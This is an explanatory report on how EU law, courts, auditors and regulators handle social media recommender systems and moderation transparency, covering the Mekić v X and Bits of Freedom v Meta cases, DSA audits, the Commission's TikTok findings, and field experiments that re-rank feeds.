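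X appealed and released the Guano notes, but blacked out large parts of them as trade secrets, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the notes in full, considered X's objections section by section, and ruled largely in his favour on 14 April 2026. X couldn't explain, for example, how showing one user the labels on his own account would help people evade its moderation. The court let X withhold employees' names, as well as the exact times of automated actions, which could show bot operators how fast X's systems respond.

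Information-law researchers Irion, Leerssen and Metikos reached a similar view in an expert opinion for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG* ("The right of access under Article 15 GDPR"). They argued that disclosing Guano data carries little risk because the data show the results of moderation and not its logic. The notes therefore usefully complement published code, which contains the logic but not the results for any one person.

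Mekić is not a typical user. He has more than 20,000 followers, was writing a doctorate on automated decisions and could represent himself in court. Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) quotes him as saying, "Twitter doesn't want to be transparent." Settling what X had to disclose about a five-day restriction took 30 months of legal action, and few people would go to that trouble.

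### Demotions are harder to prove than removals

Anyone could confirm part of Mekić's restriction by searching for his account. As Leerssen points out, a demotion in the recommendations is much harder to prove.

Suppose a creator's posts get 1,000 views on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and the platform secretly cuts their reach by 25%. The creator would need about 63 posts from before the cut and 63 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming nothing else changed. Someone who posts once a day would need two months of data on each side, so a five-day restriction would go unnoticed. Even after a clear fall in views, the creator couldn't tell whether the platform had penalised them or changed its ranking for everyone.

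Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won a larger sum than Mekić, €27,279.03, from Meta over wrongful and undisclosed visibility restrictions. The ruling relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because the events took place before the DSA applied. Leerssen expects most users to need help from regulators, auditors and researchers with access to internal data.

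Critics object to the duty to give reasons itself. Techdirt complains that the ruling in Mekić's favour forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and seems to outlaw hidden restrictions on malicious users. The concern is reasonable, since a spammer who learns of a restriction can open a new account. Leerssen accepts that giving reasons could help such people but considers the problem mostly theoretical while platforms still leave many ordinary users uninformed. The appeal court reached a sensible compromise by letting X withhold a specific detail, the timestamps, once X had explained how disclosure could cause harm.

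### What a reversal rate can mean

A rejected complaint does not prove that the original decision was right. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, posted a TikTok video meant to help people think critically about misinformation. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, TikTok's automated systems flagged the video for violent and criminal behaviour, and TikTok removed it. The charity appealed and lost. TikTok cleared the penalty from its account only after the charity completed a quiz on the rules. If Full Fact is right about its video, the complaint statistics record a mistake as a correct decision.

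The percentage of complaints that lead to a reversal is therefore hard to interpret. A high rate may mean that the first decisions were poor or that the reviewers are good at finding mistakes. The two invented platforms below have the same reversal rate.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts restricted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Restricted wrongly | 2,000 | 400 |
| Complaints about wrong decisions | 1,000 | 200 |
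| Complaints about correct decisions | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 420 | 180 |
| Reversal rate | 420 ÷ 1,400 = 30% | 180 ÷ 600 = 30% |
| Wrong decisions left in place | 1,580 | 220 |

Platform A makes five times as many mistakes as Platform B, and its reviewers correct fewer than half of the mistakes they are asked to look at, while Platform B's reviewers correct 90%. If A's reviewers also corrected 90%, they would reverse 900 decisions and A's reversal rate would rise to 64%, although users would be better off. If A then reduced its mistakes to B's level, the rate would fall back to 30%.

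The rate also leaves out everyone who doesn't complain. On both platforms, half the people with a wrongly restricted post never object. For secret demotions the share would be far higher, because people can't complain about demotions they don't know about. A platform could report few complaints about demotions because it hides them well. This would be hard to see in figures that combine demotions with removals, since most of the complaints would be about removals.

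Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, writing for the DSA Observatory, argues that the DSA's standard transparency reports use the wrong measures, because counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. He wants platforms to report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of restricted posts that deserved restriction. Recall is the share of posts deserving restriction that were restricted, and calculating it requires checking posts that the platform left alone.

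Independent reviewers could estimate precision by re-examining a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. With 500 decisions from each platform, the estimated error rate would be 20% for A, give or take 3.5 percentage points, and 4% for B, give or take 1.7, so the platforms would be easy to tell apart. The reviewers would need to sample demotions and removals separately.

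Reversals by the DSA's out-of-court dispute bodies are also ambiguous because it isn't settled which rules those bodies should apply. Lorenzo Gradoni and Pietro Ortolani, also writing for the DSA Observatory, consider the platform's own terms, contract law and human rights, and suggest that human rights may offer the best balance. A platform might apply its terms correctly to a harsh political joke and still lose before a body that gives more weight to freedom of expression. The body would then be faulting the terms rather than the moderator's application of them.

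### The viewer's weaker position

Mekić could use the DSA because X had restricted something he had posted. The DSA gives viewers no similar procedure for disputing an inferred interest, for example if X concludes from a few clicks that someone is interested in gambling.

Under the GDPR, the viewer could ask X to show them a label such as "interested in gambling" and then ask X to correct or delete it. Such a label should count as personal data, because the Amsterdam District Court applied a broad definition in Mekić's data protection case that includes opinions and assessments about a person. X told the court that users can already download an archive containing information inferred about them. The court thought the archive mostly recorded what users had done, not what X had done with their data.

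Finding out how X uses the label is harder. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision only if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree. Mekić met this test because he used his account professionally and the restriction could have linked him to child abuse. A few unwanted betting videos probably wouldn't meet it, although someone recovering from a gambling addiction would have a stronger argument.

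Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta over how hard it is to find the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram and to save that choice permanently. A lasting setting would help people who want no profiling at all, but it wouldn't correct wrong inferences in a personalised feed.

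## Compliance audits, court rulings and regulators' findings

The DSA requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. In late 2024, Meta's auditor, the accounting firm EY, reported that people on Facebook and Instagram could easily reach the options for changing their feeds. Less than a year later, Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over those options. Auditors and regulators can obtain evidence that outside researchers rarely get, such as internal documents and code. But they judge whether a company has met a legal duty, so their conclusions depend on how they interpret that duty.

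### Definitions written by the companies

The DSA leaves several terms in Article 27 undefined, and some companies supplied their own definitions for the first audits. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) compared these definitions.

| Company | "Main parameters" of the recommender system | "Directly and easily accessible" controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | The criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees | A pop-up on the home page at first, then two clicks through the settings |
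| Snapchat | The primary factors that determine the output | Visible under clear headings, and available to all users |
| TikTok | Broad categories of signals | Reachable from the feed itself or by an intuitive click; the definition of "easily" is blacked out |
| Facebook | – | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" |
| YouTube and X | No definition | No definition |

A switch for a non-profiled feed that sits three taps deep in a menu, under a clear heading, would meet Snapchat's definition but not Pinterest's. Whether it met Facebook's would depend on what counts as intuitive, which is hard to judge without watching people look for the switch. Platforms routinely test design changes on users, and Chapman argues that auditors should look at the results.

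TikTok also told its auditor that options for influencing the main parameters do not include non-personalised feeds, general settings or any control that keeps certain content out of the pool of candidates. So a filter that removes a topic before scoring would not count, however well it worked.

The auditors could have rejected such definitions but had little inclination to. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, by Holznagel, reports that EY's service agreement with Meta said EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation", and that the Facebook report never explains why any of Meta's definitions is right or wrong. Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way checks whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. The published definitions do at least show what that reading is. Facebook, for example, takes "timely" handling of a user's complaint to mean 72 hours.

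### How the auditors checked

The methods varied as much as the definitions. EY audited four of the six services below, so the choice of auditor does not fully explain the differences.

| Service and auditor | How the auditor checked that people can change their feed |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings; also read code and reviewed screenshots |
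| Pinterest (EY) | Read code and documentation to confirm that opting out of profiling changed the parameters |
| Snapchat (EY) | Read code and documentation to confirm that the system used the person's choice |
| Facebook (EY) | Questioned managers and inspected the interface; relied on documents for other parts of Article 27 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Walked through the controls and evaluated their design and operation |
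| X (FTI Consulting) | Read public and internal documents; cut back its planned tests because the experts its testers needed were not available |

Chapman considers EY's audit of YouTube the most robust because EY looked at what the system recommended. But it is still a weak test of user control, because EY concluded that users' choices "influence the main parameters" without giving a figure for how much. A button that prevents only 11% of unwanted recommendations would meet that standard, just as one that removes 88% would.

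Accounts of TikTok's audit seem to conflict. Chapman quotes KPMG as finding that the options changed how the recommender system performed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) quotes KPMG as saying it could not determine whether they did so throughout the audit period, because it did not have evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. Both can be true if the options worked when KPMG examined them but nobody could reconstruct how they had worked in earlier months.

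Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, totalling about 180 pages. They trace the problem to the auditing standard, which comes from financial reporting. Auditors inspect records, interview managers, and watch or repeat a procedure to confirm that a control works on the day of the test. This is reasonable for a ledger, which will probably work the same way next month unless someone deliberately changes it, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data and engineers keep altering it.

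KPMG acknowledged the limits of its evidence and reached a negative conclusion on TikTok, while EY gave YouTube a positive one without publishing figures to support its claims. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although these are separate services with different users. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to want thorough testing if it makes a bad result more likely.

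Solarova and colleagues propose supplementing current audits with sock-puppet audits that run for weeks. They accept that these are laborious to build and often hard to reproduce. Sock-puppet audits also can't examine a company's complaint procedures or internal governance, so current audits would still be needed.

A one-time check could miss a problem with the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. An auditor who switched to Instagram's non-profiled feed would have found that it worked, but would have had to close and reopen the app to see that the choice didn't last. Holznagel notes that campaigners had already complained about this "non-sticky" option, and that EY's report did not treat it as a problem. EY had not asked whether Article 38 requires a choice to last, so it had no reason to reopen the app.

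In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 obligations, including the ban on manipulative design, because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's obligations. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows this and points out that an audit would be most useful for these duties. The big accounting firms also state in their reports that they give no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, which readers might not expect when they see a positive opinion on a recommender system.

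### The second round

Auditors were much more positive in the second round, published in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. KPMG audits TikTok, so it has an interest in how people see these audits. The analysis found no negative opinions on Articles 27 and 38. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of opinions had been negative, depending on the paragraph. On the duty to offer a feed not based on profiling, 77% of the opinions were positive and 18% were positive with comments. In the rest, the auditor could not reach a conclusion. The main remaining complaint was that many companies said too little about how they weight the parameters.

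These results are hard to reconcile with an Amsterdam court's ruling, about two months before the reports appeared, that Facebook and Instagram had breached both articles. The auditors reviewed an earlier period, but the formal complaint about the resetting feeds dates from April 2025. Companies may well have improved their disclosures between the two rounds, but the absence of negative opinions is not evidence that the controls worked.

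Auditors were more critical of how platforms handled complaints. Negative opinions rose from 15% to 24% on the duty to tell people promptly how the platform decided their complaint and what they can do next. On the similar duty towards people who report illegal content, 43% of opinions were negative. Negative opinions on statements of reasons fell from 26% to 5%, though KPMG still found many statements that came late or failed to mention automation or the available remedies. Auditors may find more faults here than in recommender systems because late or incomplete messages are easy to spot in a sample, while it is much harder to tell from a file whether a person's request changed their feed.

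X's change of auditor suggests another reason for caution. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions, some of them negative, on duties that the Commission was already investigating. For instance, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system contributes to risks. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired a different firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Only one other of the original 19 services, AliExpress, changed auditors.

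X was entitled to change auditors under the DSA, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate them. Holznagel acknowledges that X may also have failed more often because it complied less. But other companies can see that the most critical auditor of the first round lost X as a client.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and three other organisations, including the German civil-rights group GFF (2025), complained to the Irish regulator that Meta made its non-profiled feeds hard to find and didn't let people set them as the default. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom went to the Amsterdam District Court in September, using summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly issue a provisional order.

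Users could not directly access the option for a feed without profiling on the Instagram home page in the Android app, in Instagram's Reels, or on Facebook's home page and Reels. If they did find and choose it, the profiled feed returned when they closed the app or moved to another section.

The court ruled on 2 October 2025. Fabbri explains its reasoning that choosing a non-profiled feed is a deliberate act, and that a person does not deliberately reverse that choice just by moving around the app. Having to choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes the user's autonomy. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that the court therefore found a breach of Articles 27 and 38, as well as a dark pattern, a manipulative design of the kind Article 25 forbids. The DSA does not specify how long a choice must last, so the court inferred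 from the idea of a choice that it must persist. The same reasoning is the best argument for requiring the effect of a "pause this topic" button to persist.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and the option easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. On 28 October, an appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the old feeds were still in place when people voted. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Technical faults delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users.

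The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on 10 March. By then, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding but planned to contest it in full proceedings, so the appeal was mainly about urgency and money.

Meta argued that the matter was no longer urgent after the election. The court disagreed because the claims aimed to end a continuing violation and protect people's freedom to gather information, which does not depend on an election. It also noted that 4% of users, though a small share, is a large number of people.

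The court doubled the limit on Meta's total penalty from €5 million to €10 million after considering Meta's finances and how quickly the total would reach the limit. At €100,000 a day, the penalty would reach the original limit in 50 days and the new one in 100, after which further delay would add nothing. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million, which would have taken more than two and a half years to reach. If a court found that Meta had not fully complied because 4% of users still lacked the changes, the penalty would have reached the original limit on 19 February, before those users got them. The judgment doesn't settle whether Meta owes anything for that period.

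Bits of Freedom lost on two points that affect how well the control works. One was its argument that people using Instagram on an iPhone would not realise that the small "v" beside "For You" opens a menu with the non-profiled feed. The court found it plausible enough that people recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. The court may be right, but the judgment cites no test in which people tried to find the feed. Testing this with a few dozen iPhone users could have provided better evidence than either side's argument.

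Bits of Freedom had also complained that the non-profiled version lacks essential functions. The court disregarded this complaint because the organisation had not attached a claim to it. Meta can therefore comply with the order by making a user's choice of the non-profiled version last, even if few people would want to keep using that version.

Bits of Freedom reported in May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law but will not reconsider the facts. Fabbri warns that if Meta wins, Dutch users could go back to the version that people elsewhere in the EU still have.

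The courts ruled that Meta owed Dutch users a lasting choice of feed and had not provided it. They were protecting autonomy, which includes the right to make choices that turn out badly, so they did not have to decide whether those users are now better off. The ruling is therefore not evidence that non-profiled feeds are good for people. Someone who switches to one may find it calmer, or may miss posts they would have enjoyed. In the platforms' own experiments, people with roughly chronological feeds used the service much less, which could mean either.

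### How many people choose a non-profiled feed

No platform appears to have published how many people use its non-profiled feeds. The Commission was still looking for this information in August 2025, when it invited bids for research on how people interact with recommender systems. According to Fabbri, one of the research questions was how often people switch to a non-profiled feed.

Evidence about other controls suggests the number may be small. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) cites internal company data showing that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the safety tools that platforms describe in their reports to the EU. But parental-control and screen-time tools differ from a feed, and adults may behave differently.

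A single figure for use of the non-profiled feed would also be easy to misread, especially where the app resets to the profiled feed. Suppose 100 people each open an app ten times a day, and ten of them switch to the non-profiled feed every morning. If the app resets when they close it, 10% of people use the non-profiled feed, but it accounts for only ten of the 1,000 daily sessions, or 1%. If their choice lasts, the same ten people account for 100 sessions, or 10%. A company could cite the 1% as evidence that few people want the feed, even though the reset is partly responsible for the low figure.

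Even a correctly measured low figure would not show why few people use non-personalised feeds. They may prefer personalised feeds, may not know there is an alternative, or may have tried it and found that it lacked some functions. Each explanation would need a different response, and only the first would justify leaving things as they are.

The Dutch order offers an unusual opportunity to isolate the effect of the new design. Since January 2026, people in the Netherlands have had a different version of Facebook and Instagram from people in Belgium. If, hypothetically, the share of non-profiled sessions rose from 1% to 4% in the Netherlands and from 1% to 1.5% in Belgium, the new design would account for about 2.5 percentage points of the Dutch increase. Surveys in both countries could then measure whether people were more satisfied. Meta has the usage data, and the Commission could request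 it.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA require companies to inform people and offer them a choice. Articles 34 and 35 also require the largest platforms to assess the serious risks that their services create, including through recommender systems, and to reduce those risks effectively. A platform can therefore violate Articles 34 and 35 even if all its user controls work.

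On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of whatever a person interacts with. The Commission argues that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. When someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a positive sign of interest, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The finding, which could lead to a fine, bears on the old dispute about whether behaviour reveals what people want.

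The European Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm leads people into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards are inadequate. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the safeguards. TikTok uses a technique called dispersion to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission considers it ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while.

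The last allegation fits the relapses that Kaplan and colleagues saw on some of their cloned accounts, but those accounts had resumed watching videos on the topic. It is unclear whether the Commission saw the button's effect wear off by itself or after further viewing, because officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. They say they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They also say they had enough evidence without access to the exact algorithm.

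The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want instead of implicit signals such as viewing time. This would help someone who lingers on distressing videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for someone who asks for extreme dieting tips, and TikTok would still have to decide what to show the many people who never state a preference.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are still allegations, and TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

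Preliminary findings can also end without a ruling. KPMG counted 15 DSA requests for information that had led to investigations by January 2026. Two had ended in binding commitments from the company, and one in a €120 million fine for X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. If TikTok settled with such commitments, it might change its feed without anyone publicly establishing whether the Commission's tests were sound.

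The TikTok case is part of a wider campaign. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. In July, the Commission made preliminary findings about the protection of minors on TikTok and about addictive design on Facebook and Instagram. Officials told journalists that the November case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

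### What TikTok's own risk report measures

Readers can check part of the Commission's criticism against TikTok's public 2025 risk assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok recognises the problem, which it calls "Concentrated Content", and acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm people's well-being. But TikTok does not rate that risk separately. It rates a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and long hours of use, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

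The evidence for the lower rating has little to do with rabbit holes. TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that it allows. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone 20 permitted ones in a row about feeling worthless, and the removal figures would not reflect this. The report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures tools for users by how many people adopt them.

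A more useful measure would be the number of videos on the same sensitive theme in, say, every 100 a person gets, with and without dispersion. If that number fell from 12 to 4 for most people but stayed at 40 for the 1% who see the most, the average would fall even though the people at greatest risk got no help. The report would also need to give figures for the most exposed users.

TikTok may already have data for this comparison. According to an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg and cited by Martin, the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who had been shown a stream of videos about sadness and suicide and who took his own life in 2022. US senators have demanded an explanation. A control group is the best way to learn whether a safeguard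 works, but withholding one from minors without their knowledge is very hard to defend, and the public has not seen the results.

Other companies' reports have similar gaps. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a civil-society review of how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, found no substantive progress between the first and second sets of reports. Recommender systems were the part outsiders could assess least.

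### Proposed rules on engagement signals and addictive features

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. A feed that used thousands of viewing records and one survey answer a month would not rely solely on engagement, but its recommendations would hardly differ from today's. A stricter rule could require a child's explicit request to outweigh any amount of viewing, which a regulator could test with paired accounts.

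The Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law that was still forthcoming in early November 2026, may cover features other than ranking. Isola expects it could require companies to offer accessible and effective controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll. In the two-selves model, turning them off would give the reflective self a chance to step in after each video, but it wouldn't change which video the feed offers next.

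## Field experiments that change the ranking

The Dutch rulings against Meta did not settle whether people are better off with a non-profiled feed. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some users a different ranking and comparing them with users who keep the usual one. If the groups later differ in mood, opinions or how much they use the service, the ranking is the likely cause. Most of these experiments have been about American politics, so they provide more evidence about hostility between Democrats and Republicans than about whether users enjoyed the feed.

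### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test with Meta during the 2020 US election and described it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on Facebook, and more than 20,000 on Instagram. For three months, some saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the default ranking.

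Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People saw more political posts, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook users also saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

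Critics later objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the default feed may have contained less of it than usual. Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of the default feed but only 3% during the emergency measures, and 5.1% of the chronological feed throughout. The experiment would then find that switching to the chronological feed raises their share by 70%, whereas in an ordinary month the rise would be about 28%. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair but doesn't solve this problem, because the default feed being tested isn't the one people usually have.

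### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran their experiment without relying on X. In 2023, the platform let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. The researchers acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without their knowledge.

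Because people started on different feeds, the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on their original feed.

| | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who started on the other feed | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
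| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant. The algorithm increased engagement and moved people's opinions to the right, such as those on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but turning it off didn't move opinions back.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing if they later turned it off. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those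 who had never switched. A non-profiled feed therefore still reflects the algorithm's earlier influence on which accounts people follow.

The people who started on the chronological feed may also have been unusual. They made up 24% of the sample, whereas research at Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of all users opted out of the algorithmic feed. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but a stronger desire for control, for example, could have affected both which feed they chose and how they reacted to the other one.

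These two experiments give little support to the idea that a non-profiled feed is automatically better for its user. On Facebook, it showed users more untrustworthy material. On X, it had no measurable effect on wellbeing, and the estimate is precise enough that an average change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. Users in Twitter's own long-running chronological-feed group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts a day than other users.

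An average effect of zero can hide large individual effects. If a chronological feed made 30% of people happier and 30% unhappier by the same amount, the average would not change, but letting people choose would benefit the first group without harming the second. A platform could also improve a chronological feed without profiling anyone, for example by adding quality filters and rules for variety, which the companies' own "chronological" test feeds typically included.

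### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' own judgements, without Twitter's participation. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

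The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left people feeling worse about the opposing political side (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological tweets overall (by 0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed.

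But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A ranking that people endorse may therefore show them more of what they already agree with. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side deliberately, even if they favour their own racial or religious group only out of habit. In that case, asking them to reflect won't remove the political bias, and a service that follows their wishes will preserve it.

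A small change to how the ranking broke ties reduced the problem. Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the first version broke ties at random. Suppose a person says they want more tweets like 14 of the 20, and four of those 14 are hostile. Choosing ten of the 14 at random would include about three hostile tweets on average. Putting hostile tweets last among the ties would include none, and the person would still get ten tweets they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues tried this kind of tie-breaking and found much less hostility, without the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

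Nobody used the stated-preference feed in practice. The pool also had only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and may have contained few courteous tweets from the other side. Changing what people engage with might matter as much as changing the formula. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users and traced the mismatch between the feeds and the users' stated values to conflicts in the users' own engagement.

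### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Researchers have to let people use a new ranking to learn how they respond to it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with a browser extension that rearranged the For You feed as it loaded. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer before the 2024 election. They used their normal feed for three days, then either the rearranged feed or an unchanged one for seven days.

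A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what people normally saw. In one experiment, the extension pushed them far down the feed, and in the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the person's own politics.

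Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the usual change in American attitudes. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small.

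People also felt better while using the cleaner feed. In short surveys placed among the posts, they reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. This is the clearest benefit to users themselves in any of these experiments, but it may not last. A survey after the experiment asked about the previous week and found no significant difference in emotions.

The effect on engagement with X is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published a later version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who saw a feed with less partisan animosity spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

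About three quarters of participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means a company could shift its users' political feelings, in either direction, without most of them noticing. These participants had agreed to an experiment, but ordinary users would have to rely on the platform to tell them about such a change.

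### Five rankings for six months

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition among researchers and two themselves. The 9,386 participants were American adults, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings. The others each had one of these:

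- Raise constructive posts, such as those showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Raise constructive posts and lower insulting or outraged ones.
- Replace political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones that a language model predicts both sides would value.
- Add news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they became cooler towards their own side. Only two rankings had a significant effect individually. The one that raised constructive posts and lowered hostile ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. Added news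 did not make people measurably better informed.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, with an index of those experiences falling by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts that defied stereotypes. Both showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow, and may have displaced posts they cared about. The ranking that lowered insults and outrage reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience, so it is the most promising of the five for a company that wants to serve both society and its users.

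The choice is harder for the news ranking, which slightly reduced hostility but also slightly annoyed its users. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on whose interests the ranking should serve. A company that judged it only by user satisfaction would drop it. If the company kept it, it would be asking users to accept a worse feed for the public good and should explain why.

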